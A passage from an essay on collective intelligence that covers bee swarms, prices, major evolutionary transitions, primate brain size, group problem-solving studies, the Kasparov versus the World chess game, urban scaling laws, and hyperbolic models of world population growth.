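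People correct one another best when a mistake is easier to recognise than a solution is to find. A mathematician who could never have discovered a proof may still spot the line where it fails. Correction also requires people to speak up, and a junior doctor may not want to contradict a surgeon. Groups face a choice between keeping people apart, so that their errors cancel, and bringing them together, so that they can correct one another. Scout bees partly avoid this choice because they hear about a site from another bee but then inspect it themselves.

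#### Dividing the work

A group can also know more than any member because its members know different things. AI Impacts cites *I, Pencil*, an essay about the many skills needed to make an ordinary pencil. Different people fell the cedar and mine the graphite, and those who make the lacquer may know nothing about either. One person would need a very long time to learn all of it.

Dividing work among teams carries the risk that nobody understands how the pieces fit together. In 1999 NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter because one team's software produced figures in pound-force seconds and another's expected newton-seconds. Each team could do its own part, but the connection between them failed. Such connections play the same role in an institution as weights in a neural network or dances in a swarm of bees.

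#### Writing and rules

Writing lets a group keep knowledge that none of its living members discovered, and rules let people use such knowledge without understanding it. An electrician who follows the wiring code benefits from investigations of fires that happened before they were born, without needing to know about the fires or even why a particular rule exists.

People can follow a rule without knowing the reason for it, so they may not notice when the reason no longer applies. A building code may also go unchanged for years until a committee meets, whereas a brain revises its connections all the time.

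#### Prices

Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that a society has to use knowledge that nobody has as a whole. Much of this knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as which ship is about to leave half empty or which machine is idle. A central planner could not collect it all before it went out of date.

Prices solve part of this problem, because buyers can respond to a shortage without knowing its cause, as the café owners did with coffee. In Hayek's example, when tin becomes more expensive, some users switch to substitutes. The prices of those substitutes then rise too, which affects even people who have never bought tin. Prices also give people a reason to act on what they know. A trader who hears early that a tin mine has closed can profit by buying tin, which raises the price for everyone else before the shortage arrives.

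Hayek's argument explains how a market can handle more knowledge than any planner, but it doesn't show that the market solves the problem people most want solved. Prices give more weight to people with more money, so in a famine grain may leave a district where people are starving but can't pay for it. Traders can also share errors, just as Condorcet's voters can. When they all believe that house prices can only rise, house prices reflect that error.

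### Why the parts cooperate

A scout bee has nothing to gain by exaggerating the quality of a nest site. Worker bees seldom lay eggs that survive, and their genes reach the next generation mainly through the queen, so a bad nest harms the scout that advertised it as much as it harms the others. An estate agent on commission, by contrast, can gain by exaggerating the quality of a mediocre flat.

The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry put this problem at the centre of a theory of how complex life evolved. In 1995 they described a series of major transitions, in which separate units combined into a new unit that reproduces or acts as a whole. Separate genes joined into chromosomes, simple cells merged into complex ones, single cells formed animals and plants, and solitary insects formed colonies. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry looked for changes in how living things store and transmit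 information. They also noted, as *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* explains, that units that once reproduced independently could afterwards reproduce only as parts of the larger whole. For example, the complex cell probably arose when a bacterium began living inside another microbe, and neither partner's descendants could live alone again.

The difficulty is that natural selection also acts on the parts. A cell that divides faster than its neighbours leaves more descendants within the body, even if it kills the body, as in cancer. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, argues that a transition could proceed stably only if something limited such conflict.

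Beginning life as a single cell is a very effective way for animals to limit conflict among their cells. The body's cells are then almost genetically identical, so a liver cell loses little by giving up its own reproduction to support sperm or eggs that carry the same genes. Bourke suggests that conflict was therefore absent when the first many-celled bodies evolved from clones. Insect colonies began as families whose members differed genetically, and they had conflict from the start, for instance over who should replace the founding queen. Honeybee workers still police one another by eating eggs that other workers have laid.

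This suggests that a whole depends more on enforcement when its parts have less in common. A company's employees are usually unrelated and can leave whenever they like, so the company needs a lot of enforcement.

### Are firms and states new individuals?

Human societies divide labour, organise in layers and punish cheats. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023) describes the proposal that society is, or may become, a new level of individual that dominates people as an ant colony dominates its ants. Yohay Carmel lists six steps, from the first farming settlements through cities, city-states, kingdoms and empires to a single global network. At each step, societies grew larger and more specialised, and their members found it harder to live without them.

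Firms suppress some conflict with salaries, audits and the threat of dismissal, and states add police and courts. But these methods are much weaker than sharing nearly all one's genes, and they can create new conflicts. Wells Fargo, an American bank, set sales targets meant to align its employees' interests with its own, and employees met them by opening millions of accounts without customers' permission.

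Firms and states do much worse on reproduction. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, argues that natural selection can build a new kind of individual only if there is a population of such individuals that produce their own offspring. Human societies occasionally split or found colonies, but mostly they grow or shrink. People still have children without needing a firm or a state to reproduce for them.

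Nejad Kourki, drawing on the biologist Daniel McShea, argues that growth is a poor substitute for reproduction. Complex adaptations such as eyes arise through repeated selection among many varied offspring, whereas a society that only spreads produces few variants, and produces them slowly. McShea also objects that people belong to overlapping groups, such as a church, a union and a company, while a cell belongs to one body. People's specialisations are mostly reversible, so an accountant can become a baker, but a nerve cell will not become a muscle cell. Finally, the parts of a new biological individual tend to become simpler, and there is little sign that people have.

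Dinah Davison and Richard Michod defend the idea by changing what reproduces. They suggest that selection acts on bundles of traditions, such as the skills for hunting large game, instead of on groups of people. Nejad Kourki objects that a tradition is more like a trait than like an organism. The suggestion fits modern institutions in one respect, since people copy constitutions, accounting rules and company structures far more often than states or firms produce new ones. But people usually choose and redesign what they copy deliberately, which isn't much like natural selection.

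Firms and states therefore fail the strict test for new individuals, but they could still be intelligent, just as a brain thinks even though it can't reproduce by itself. The failure matters because evolution gave the parts of a body or a swarm a strong common interest and then tuned how they work together. If nothing comparable has happened to institutions, their competence has to come from design, learning and imitation, and we should expect their members to pursue aims of their own.

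### Did each explosion create a new social mind?

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, apply the idea of major transitions to the history of intelligence. They argue that each earlier intelligence explosion created a new social unit of thinking rather than improving individual brains. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language let knowledge build up across generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy turned social intelligence into institutions that could plan over longer periods than any person in them. They expect AI to continue the series.

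Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts. He did not understand what the accounts did for the economy as a whole, and they conclude that the system was "functionally more intelligent than he was".

With written accounts, a temple could work out whether its barley would last until the next harvest, which no scribe could have done by remembering thousands of deliveries. But a part's ignorance of the system's purpose is weak evidence that the system is intelligent. A donkey that turns a millstone knows nothing about bread, and the mill isn't intelligent. A senior official may also have understood what the accounts were for. And keeping track of grain is only one task, so the system is more like a pocket calculator than a mind that can solve many kinds of problem.

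The theory of major transitions gives Evans and colleagues less support than they suggest. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's original list of transitions included the change from primate societies to human societies through language. But *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model* reports that critics have pointed out that this change doesn't meet the criterion that previously independent creatures merge into a higher-level individual. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) distinguishes changes in how information is stored from changes that also create a new unit of selection. Language and writing are changes in storage. They may still have been very important for intelligence, but they did not make a society into something like an organism.

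### Did social life make primates clever?

The psychologist Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis holds that primate intelligence grew with group size. A monkey in a large group has to keep track of allies, rivals and favours owed, and this may have selected for bigger brains. In 1992 Dunbar found that primates with a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain that does much of its information processing, tend to live in larger groups. Extending the pattern to humans gave a natural group size of about 150, now known as Dunbar's number.

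The claim by Evans and colleagues that primate intelligence grew with group size and "not habitat difficulty" is far from settled. *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017) used a much larger sample of species and accounted for how closely related they were. It found that fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters of the same body size, while group size and mating system made no clear difference. In an account of the research for Springer Nature, DeCasien gives two possible reasons why fruit-eaters have larger brains. Fruit is scattered, seasonal and often hard to open, so finding and eating it may take more thought, and it also supplies more of the energy a large brain needs.

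*Whatever you want* (Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind, 2019) showed how easily such results change. It tested six possible explanations of brain size, including group size, lifespan and fruit in the diet, in every combination on 40 species. Fruit was a significant predictor of total brain size in 26 of the 32 models that included it, but never of neocortex size. The number of females in a group predicted neocortex size in all 32 models that included it, but total brain size in only four. With newer data and a correction for shared ancestry, Dunbar's number fell from 150 to 22, with a range of uncertainty from far below one person to more than 300 million.

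*Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) found that, across 128 primate species, leaf-eating was associated with smaller brains and complex mating systems with larger ones. Group size had a slightly negative effect, which seems to come entirely from lemurs and their close relatives. Social life may therefore matter even if group size is a poor measure of it.

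Dunbar (2024), in *The social brain hypothesis*, replies that the hypothesis is about what limits group size, whereas the critics ask what limits brain size, and that food is an unsurprising answer to their question. Four analyses that compared possible causal routes found that larger groups favoured larger brains, which then favoured a better diet. Dunbar also thinks predictions for humans should use the pattern among apes rather than the pattern among all primates, which would change the estimate considerably.

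Dunbar adds that all but five of more than fifty published analyses support the link between brains and groups. But Wartel and colleagues point out that most earlier studies took their brain measurements from one of only two collections. The results are therefore not fully independent, which makes the count weaker evidence than it seems. The studies that favour diet have the same weakness.

Evidence from other animals is mixed. *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* (2025) supports a social explanation for brain size, while *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (2026) finds that ecology explains it instead in octopuses, squid and their relatives.

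A more basic problem is that Dunbar's hypothesis, even if completely right, conflicts with Evans and colleagues' claim that the earlier explosions were not improvements in individual brains. Dunbar argues that life in groups led to bigger brains in individual animals.

### The cultural ratchet

Their second link is stronger. Knowledge builds up across generations without anyone having to rediscover it all, which the psychologist Michael Tomasello calls the "cultural ratchet". Invention adds knowledge, and faithful teaching and copying keep it from being lost, much as a ratchet lets a wheel turn forwards but not back. Chimpanzees in some places crack nuts with stones and pass the habit on, but they don't seem to improve it much over generations.

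A group can accumulate far more techniques by passing them on more reliably, even if nobody becomes more inventive. Suppose each generation passes on 90% of its techniques and invents ten new ones. The stock levels off at 100, where each generation loses ten and gains ten. If people pass on 99% instead, the stock levels off at 1,000.

In this example, collective ability grows greatly with no change in anyone's brain, as Evans and colleagues claim. But the growth still ends. It would become an explosion only if a larger stock of techniques helped people invent faster or teach better.

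People may copy less faithfully than the image of a ratchet suggests. According to Nejad Kourki, the philosopher Kim Sterelny points out that people in small-scale societies usually learn from several others and from their own experience, and seldom copy a single expert closely. This need not weaken the ratchet, because a technique learned from several teachers can survive even if one of them forgets part of it, much as a majority vote can be right even if some voters are wrong.

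### Did individual brains matter too?

Our ancestors' brains tripled in size over roughly the past four million years. In *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) think this probably brought large gains in cognitive ability, partly because larger brains tend to have more neurons. But cognitive ability doesn't depend on size alone. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (2024), *Homo floresiensis*, a human species about a metre tall, made sophisticated tools with a brain of about 430 cubic centimetres, less than a third the size of ours.

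A ratchet also needs learners who can use it. In the 1960s, psychologists began raising a chimpanzee called Washoe among people and taught her well over a hundred signs. She had far more access to human culture than any wild chimpanzee, yet she could learn only a little of it. A human child in the same house would have learned to talk, and later to read. The society around them would have been the same, so the difference lay in their brains and bodies.

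Culture and brains may have driven each other's growth. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) models this possibility. When there is more worth learning, a brain that can store more becomes more useful, and larger brains then allow the stock of knowledge to grow. If this happened, it makes little sense to ask whether the social group or the individual brain was responsible for the growth.

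In González-Forero and Gómez-Robles's model, social life plays a smaller role. The model best matched the brain and body size of modern humans when people faced 60% of their challenges alone against the environment, 30% in cooperation with a partner and 10% in competition between groups. Cooperation between peers made brains smaller, since people could rely on each other's skills. Brains grew large when even skilled people kept benefiting from learning, possibly because of accumulated culture. The researchers chose those percentages because they gave the right sizes, so the match doesn't prove that our ancestors lived that way. But the model shows that a group can become more capable while its members need less brainpower of their own.

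The fossil record is clearer about the past ten thousand years. Human brains have not grown in that time, and González-Forero and Gómez-Robles cite evidence that they have shrunk. Farming, writing, states and world markets all appeared in the same period, so bigger brains can't explain them. Evans and colleagues' account therefore fits the time since the first cities much better than the millions of years before, when individual brains and social life were changing together.

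## How much more intelligent are groups than their members?

Most of the improvement in human problem-solving over the past ten thousand years must come from how people learn, keep records and work together, not from bigger brains. Researchers have tried to measure how much working together adds, in groups as small as two and in cities of millions. The answer depends heavily on the task and on whether they compare a group with its average member or its best one.

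### Small groups on short tasks

The oldest evidence comes from psychologists who gave the same problems to individuals and to groups. In the experiments that AI Impacts collected, the groups usually did better. Gurnee (1936) found that groups learned mazes faster than individuals and made fewer false moves. Gordon (1924) averaged people's estimates of weight and found that the averages were more accurate than the individual estimates, especially when more people contributed.

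Extra people didn't always help. Taylor and Faust (1952) used a version of twenty questions, in which players identify an object by asking yes-or-no questions. Groups beat individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs, and individuals used fewer person-minutes per problem. McHaney and colleagues (2015) found that groups whose members had worked together before detected lies better than newly formed groups, which had done no better than individuals in earlier research.

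A group can also beat its average member without real teamwork. Suppose each of four people working alone has a 30% chance of solving a puzzle. The chance that at least one of them solves it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. A group that solves 76% of such puzzles has therefore done no better than four people working alone, plus someone who can recognise the right answer. In 1955 Irving Lorge and Herbert Solomon showed that this could explain much of the success of Shaw's groups of four, whose members had seemed to benefit greatly from correcting one another.

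### Is there an IQ for groups?

*Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) examines whether a group that does well at one task also does well at others. Individuals who score well on one mental test tend to score well on most, and psychologists call the common factor behind the scores *g*, or general intelligence.

In the first of two studies, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and other tasks, and then played draughts against a computer. In the second, 152 groups of two to five people tried a wider range of tasks, ending with an architectural design problem.

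Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest. A single factor, which the researchers named *c*, accounted for 43% of the variation in scores in the first study and 44% in the second. In the first study, the draughts score had a correlation of 0.52 with *c* but only 0.18 with the members' average intelligence. Groups with a higher *c* had members who were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and their conversations were less dominated by a few people. They also had more women, mostly because women scored higher on the eye test.

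The 43% figure is less impressive than it sounds. The average correlation between two tasks in the first study was 0.28. If every pair of five tasks has that correlation, the first factor accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.28)/5, or about 42% of the variation. Even five unrelated tasks would give at least 20%. With a correlation of 0.28, a group's score on one task accounts for only about 8% of the variation in its score on another. The comparison with members' intelligence is also uncertain, because 40 groups are too few to detect a modest correlation reliably.

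Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-examined six samples and found that *c* explained little of the variation in scores on many tasks. They also suspected that some of the correlation between tasks came from people who weren't trying. A group that makes little effort tends to do badly on every task, which can make the scores look as if they reflect a common ability.

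The results also depend on who runs the study. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reviewed 19 samples and found that every attempt by Woolley and her co-authors to reproduce the factor had succeeded, while every independent attempt had partly or completely failed. In the pooled results, *c* correlated at 0.26 with performance on separate tasks. Members' average IQ correlated at only 0.06 in the few samples that measured it, but three earlier reviews of group performance had put that figure at 0.28, about the same as for *c*. An independent experiment, *High-performing teams* (2024), found no link between group performance and turn-taking, skill at reading other people or the share of women.

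The largest analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), pooled 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor, *c*. According to Carnegie Mellon University, how members worked together was about twice as important for predicting *c* as their individual skill. Woolley also co-wrote this paper, so it doesn't settle the question of independent replication. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) has since divided the factor into collective memory, attention and reasoning, which fits the data better than the alternatives tested.

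Groups probably differ in some general ability, though it may be weaker than *g* and depend more on the members' own intelligence than Woolley first thought. But even a perfectly measured *c* would only rank groups against other groups, so it couldn't show how much more intelligent a group is than its members.

### Kasparov versus the World

In 1999 Microsoft hosted a much larger contest between a group and an individual. Garry Kasparov, the strongest chess player in the world, played White against anyone who wanted to vote on Black's moves over the internet. The game began on 21 June and lasted four months. *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) reports that about three million people visited the site and that the number of voters soon rose to about 5,000. Marko had helped coordinate the World's discussions, so this is partly an insider's account.

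Microsoft appointed four young coaches to advise the voters: Etienne Bacrot, aged 16, Florin Felecan, 19, Irina Krush, 15, and Elisabeth Pähtz, 14. According to Krush and Regan's *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (1999), Kasparov's move appeared every other day at 3 p.m. New York time, along with the coaches' recommendations. People could vote until 9 a.m. the next day, and the move with the most votes was played.

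The World surprised Kasparov at move 10 with a queen move that nobody was known to have played before. Krush had found the move, explained it on the game's bulletin board and told Pähtz about it, and it won the vote. Kasparov called it "an important contribution to chess".

After that, a working group formed around Krush. Most voters saw only the coaches' recommendations, but some argued over possible moves on the bulletin board, and 10 to 20 of them became its regular, respected analysts. Krush collected ideas from them and from a group of Russian grandmasters in a branching record of possible moves and replies. With this record, people didn't have to repeat each other's work, and voters could see the reasons for a recommendation. Krush's recommendation won every vote from move 10 to move 50, sometimes against the other three coaches and once by less than half a percentage point.

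By move 50, Kasparov had a queen and one pawn against the World's queen and two pawns. Computers have since proved that the position was a draw. At move 51, the World rejected Krush's recommendation for the first time in months, by 39% to 34%. Someone then claimed to have rigged the vote. Microsoft said this was impossible, but a player called Martin Sims then alone produced 5% of the votes for a move that gave away the queen. Krush and most of the analysts also lost the vote at move 52, after two coaches and the moderator favoured a different move.

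Later computer analysis shows that the position was still a draw after both votes, so the majority didn't lose the game by overruling the experts. The World lost the game at move 54, when it gave up a pawn on Krush's recommendation, which many of the bulletin board's analysts supported. Bacrot had suggested a queen move that would have saved the game. The analysts had relied partly on computer tables for simpler positions, so many of them made the same mistake and didn't discover it by discussing the move.

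Four moves later, an email failure delayed Krush's advice and the World chose a move that its analysts knew would lose quickly. Voters then chose to give away their queen in protest. Microsoft threw out that result because of ballot stuffing, and Kasparov won at move 62.

In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky points out that Kasparov's brain beat thousands of times as much brain matter in his game against the World. He thinks people combine inefficiently because speech carries so little information between them, so one slightly more talented and practised person can beat a thousand others. He was replying to Chollet, an AI researcher who had argued that civilisation as a whole improves intelligence and that no single AI could outdo it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published the reply.

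One game is a small sample, and this one nearly ended differently. If the World had followed Bacrot's advice at move 54 and then defended correctly, we might now be citing the game as proof that a crowd can equal a champion. The number of people on each side is also misleading. Most voters did nothing but vote, so Kasparov was in effect playing a few dozen serious analysts, and he had assistants and a computer. He later said he had never put as much effort into any other game.

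The game also shows a large gain from organisation. In 1996 Anatoly Karpov, a former world champion, had easily beaten an internet crowd that had no such coaches. Krush and her fellow coaches would have had little chance against Kasparov on their own, but with the analysts they held him level for more than fifty moves. In a game that began in 2006, another internet crowd beat Arno Nickel, a correspondence chess grandmaster, although by then both sides were using very strong computers.

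Despite these objections, Yudkowsky is right on the narrower point that thousands of people did not add up to a player thousands of times as strong, or even one clearly stronger than Kasparov. But speech was only one obstacle for the World team, which also had poor voting rules, absent coaches and a lost email.

### The collective brain

A society can work on a problem for centuries. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes societies as collective brains and argues that their inventiveness depends mainly on how many people learn from one another and how well connected they are, and much less on how clever each person is. On this view, the cultural ratchet depends partly on population size.

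Henrich set out the mechanism in a 2004 model. Everyone in a generation tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous one. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few people, through luck or insight, do better. More learners make it likelier that at least one will surpass the original, and the next generation can then copy that person. The average change in skill per generation is

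$$\Delta \bar z = -\alpha + \beta(0.577 + \ln N)$$

Here *N* is the number of learners, α is how far a typical copy falls short and β is how much the copies vary. A group maintains a skill only if *N* is at least e^(α/β − 0.577). That is about 600 people for a skill with α/β = 7, and about 4,500 for a harder one with α/β = 9. A small society could therefore keep simple skills and lose difficult ones, even though its members are as clever as anyone else.

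Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than ten thousand years ago. When Europeans arrived, perhaps 4,000 people lived there, with one of the simplest tool kits known. Their ancestors had made bone tools and eaten fish, but evidence of both largely disappears between about 4,000 and 3,000 years ago. Henrich suggested that the Tasmanians were too few to maintain the more difficult skills.

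Critics such as the anthropologist Dwight Read doubt that the Tasmanians lost anything they needed. They may have given up fishing because seals, shellfish and wallabies supplied more food for less work. Bone tools may have become less useful for similar reasons. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues criticised the assumption in Henrich's model that everyone copies the single best performer, and argued that the archaeological evidence doesn't support a general link between population size and cultural complexity. Tasmania is only one case, and nobody knows how many people lived there when the tools disappeared, so it is more useful as an illustration of Henrich's idea than as a test of it.

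Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) compared the fishing tools of ten societies in Oceania at about the time of early European contact. The smallest, Malekula, had about 1,100 people and 13 kinds of tool. The largest, Hawaii, had about 275,000 people and 71 kinds. Larger populations generally had more kinds of tool, and more complicated ones, though not always. The Trobriand Islands had 8,000 people and 19 kinds, while Yap had fewer than 5,000 people and 43 kinds.

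If population explains these figures, its effect is weak, since Hawaii had 250 times as many people as Malekula but only five or six times as many kinds of tool. Causation could also run the other way, because better fishing equipment can feed more people. Mark Collard and colleagues found that, among hunter-gatherers elsewhere, the risk of food shortages predicted the complexity of tools better than population did.

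An experiment can at least establish the direction of cause and effect. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) showed players of a computer game how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, then put them in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16, where they could learn from each other between attempts. The larger groups lost less of what they had been taught, improved on it more often and were more likely to keep both skills. This supports Henrich's mechanism, although a game played in groups of up to 16 can't show whether the same thing happened to a society over thousands of years.

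More connections don't always help a group. In a later experiment by Derex and Boyd, groups whose members could see only some of one another's work reached more complex solutions than groups whose members could see all of it. Members of the fully connected groups copied the same early success, so fewer of them explored alternatives that could later have been combined.

### What happens when a city doubles in size?

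Cities allow a comparison on a far larger scale. In 2007 Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues reported that many urban quantities follow a simple law:

$$Y = Y_0N^{\beta}$$

*N* is now a city's population, *Y* is some total such as wages or patents, and *Y*₀ is a constant. (The β here is unrelated to Henrich's.) If β is 1, doubling the population doubles the total. For wages, economic output and other products of people's interactions, β was often near 1.15. A city twice as large would produce 2^1.15 (about 2.22) times as much, or 11% more per person. For patents β was about 1.27, or 21% more per person with each doubling. Road surface had a β of about 0.83, so larger cities had less road surface per person.

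At 11% per doubling, the gain is slow. By this law, a city of ten million produces only about twice as much per person as a city of 100,000, despite having a hundred times as many people. Not all of that gain reflects greater intelligence, because ambitious and highly educated people often move to large cities, which raises output there even if the city does nothing to improve their thinking. Serious crime had an exponent of about 1.16, so whatever makes large cities more productive seems to increase crime per person too.

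Bettencourt and colleagues also derived a singularity in the mathematical sense. Suppose a city's growth depends on what it produces, so that its population grows in proportion to *N*^β. With β above 1, a larger city grows by a higher percentage each year, and its population reaches infinity after a time

$$t_c = \frac{1}{(\beta - 1)g}$$

where *g* is its present growth rate. A city growing at 2% a year with β = 1.15 would get there in about 333 years. Long before that, it would run out of something, such as water or land. Bettencourt and colleagues propose that a major innovation can reset the process and delay the singularity, but that each new innovation must come sooner than the last. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Save 2050*, a proposal for a worldwide forecasting system, build on this argument and conclude that such delays are not a final solution if the intervals keep shrinking.

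The derivation assumes that a single city moves along the curve as it grows, but the evidence comes mainly from comparing different cities at the same time. Greater Tokyo has been the world's largest urban area for decades, and its population growth has roughly stopped instead of speeding up.

The exponent depends on where researchers draw a city's borders. Suppose a city has twice as many residents as a town, with the same output per resident. If commuters from outside the city's official border add 11% to its output, and the town has no such commuters, comparing output with the number of residents gives an exponent of 1.15, even though size has made nobody more productive. Elsa Arcaute and colleagues (2015) tested the problem by redrawing the cities of England and Wales in many ways, using population density and commuting. Most quantities grew roughly in proportion to population, and where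 they did not, the exponent varied with the choice of border.

Shalizi raised a different objection in 2011. He reanalysed American data and found that a city's size explained little of the difference in output per person between cities. A curve in which output per person rises with the logarithm of population fitted about as well as Bettencourt and colleagues' law. Growth that follows the logarithmic curve still speeds up but never reaches infinity at a finite date, so the data give little reason to believe in the predicted singularity.

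### Which tasks gain from numbers?

In both Henrich's model and Bettencourt's law, extra people help, but each addition to a large group helps less than the same addition to a small one. Many other tasks have a strict limit. Computer scientists describe it with Amdahl's law. If a fraction *s* of a job has to be done in sequence, and *n* workers share the rest perfectly, they finish faster than one worker by a factor of

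$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/n}$$

If 10% of a job is sequential, ten workers finish it about five times as fast as one. A thousand workers finish it about ten times as fast, which is the limit for any number of workers. Real groups do worse because their members also have to talk. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to consult each other, and a thousand people form almost 500,000.

People can divide a job well when they can work on its parts separately and combine the results easily, as in counting a country's population. Searching for a new drug also divides well, since thousands of chemists can test different compounds and only one has to succeed. Division works badly when each step depends on the one before and the reasons for a step are hard to pass on. A crowd would struggle to write a novel with a carefully prepared ending, because each writer would need to know what the others intended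 as well as what they had written.

In another experiment that AI Impacts describes, Thorndike (1938) found this contrast in crosswords. Groups beat individuals at solving them but not at making them. Solvers can work on different clues and check an answer against the letters that cross it, whereas a setter who changes one word may have to change many others.

Connections between the parts of a task don't always put a group at a disadvantage, though. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) asked people to assign students to rooms under rules about who could live near whom. They made the problem harder by adding students, rooms and rules. Groups were less efficient than the most efficient individual on simple versions but more efficient on complex ones, even though the parts of the complex problems depended more on one another. Groups' answers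 were still better than those of all but the highest-scoring individuals.

The room problem suits a group because everyone can see the current plan and test a change without knowing why someone made the last one. Krush's record of possible moves gave the chess analysts a similar advantage. Writing a problem down this way can split one long line of thought into pieces that different people can work on, sometimes centuries apart. It works less well for a half-formed idea that someone can't yet explain, and adding people doesn't remove that difficulty.

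## Did human history accelerate as an intelligence explosion would?

A larger population is slightly more inventive, and its inventions can feed a still larger population. The historical claim depends on this kind of feedback loop. We have no measurements of intelligence from the Bronze Age, but historians have estimated its population and output. If such a loop drove history, the percentage growth rates of population and output should have risen over time.

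### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Let *A* be the quantity that grows, such as population. In exponential growth, *A* grows in proportion to its size:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA, \qquad A(t) = A_0e^{kt}$$

The growth rate *k* is constant, so *A* takes the same time to double whatever its size. At 1% a year, that is about 69 years.

In hyperbolic growth, *A* appears with a power *r* greater than 1:

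$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

The percentage growth rate is now *kA*^(r−1), which rises as *A* does. Dividing by *A*^r and integrating from the starting size *A*₀ gives

$$\frac{1}{A_0^{\,r-1}} - \frac{1}{A^{\,r-1}} = (r-1)kt$$

The left side reaches its largest possible value, 1/*A*₀^(r−1), when *A* is infinite. The right side keeps rising with time, so *A* must become infinite at a definite date:

$$t^* = \frac{1}{(r-1)\,k\,A_0^{\,r-1}}$$

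This is the calculation that earlier sent a growing city's population to infinity.

When *r* is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Suppose a population takes 800 years to double, then 400, then 200, and so on. Infinitely many of these periods add up to only 1,600 years. After ten doublings the population is 1,024 times its original size, and all the remaining doublings fit into the next nineteen months. A population that kept doubling every 800 years would only have quadrupled in 1,600 years.

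A smaller *r* only postpones the date. If *r* is 1.55, each doubling takes about 68% as long as the last, and the same population reaches infinity after about 2,500 years. Real populations can't become infinite, but a hyperbola may describe their growth well for a long time before something interrupts it, just as an exponential curve describes the growth of bacteria in a dish until they run out of food.

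### Friday, 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a hyperbola for world population in *Science*. They collected 24 estimates covering almost two thousand years and arrived at

$$N = \frac{1.79\times10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left. In the notation above, *r* is about 2.01, so each doubling takes about half as long as the last. The equation missed their data by only about 7% on average.

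It put the infinity late in 2026, give or take five and a half years. Yakovenko (2025) explains in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that the date in the title, Friday, 13 November, was partly a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday. Von Foerster did not expect the prediction to come true. TIME reported in 1960 that he wanted to draw attention to the need for birth control.

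Most animals compete when they become crowded, so their populations level off, as a fruit fly population does in a milk bottle. People, however, can talk to each other and form coalitions. To explain their equation, von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that a whole population might become so closely linked that it acted like one player in a game against nature, and that a larger coalition would play better. They proposed this theory of collective intelligence fifty years before Shalizi's blog post, but their only evidence was the shape of the curve, which other mechanisms could also produce.

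The date has now passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive. In the table below, the estimates up to 1990 are those the economist Kremer used in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), and the last comes from Yakovenko.

| Year | Equation (billions) | Estimated population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 1000 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 1500 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 1800 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
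| 1900 | 1.48 | 1.63 |
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 |
| 2023 | about 50 | 8.06 |

The equation fits well from 1800 to 1960, although its figures are always somewhat low. It fits badly for the ancient world, because these estimates of ancient population are much higher than those it was based on. It fits even worse further back, since it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

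Population stayed above the curve until the 1990s, although people often say it left the curve in 1960. Its growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, according to a 2020 essay by David Roodman for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Under the equation, the rate would have kept rising, from 1.5% in 1960 to 2.7% in 1990 and 14% in 2020.

Yakovenko refitted the population data from 10,000 BC to 2023 and found hyperbolic growth only between about 1700 and 2000. Until 3000 BC, population grew roughly exponentially and doubled about every 1,900 years. Growth then sped up gradually until around 1700, when the number of people added each year suddenly began to rise much faster. From then until 2000, population followed a hyperbola that would become infinite in 2030, and after that it fell below the curve.

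Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, reach a similar conclusion by a different method. If growth is hyperbolic, 1 divided by the growth rate should fall in a straight line towards zero. They find that it did so for about 290 years of the industrial era, but that the pattern has reversed for the past six decades. They also find that population hardly grew for more than five hundred years around the time of the Roman Empire. A single hyperbola from antiquity to 1960 therefore looks doubtful, but one that begins around 1700 fits Shalizi's dates for the singularity fairly well.

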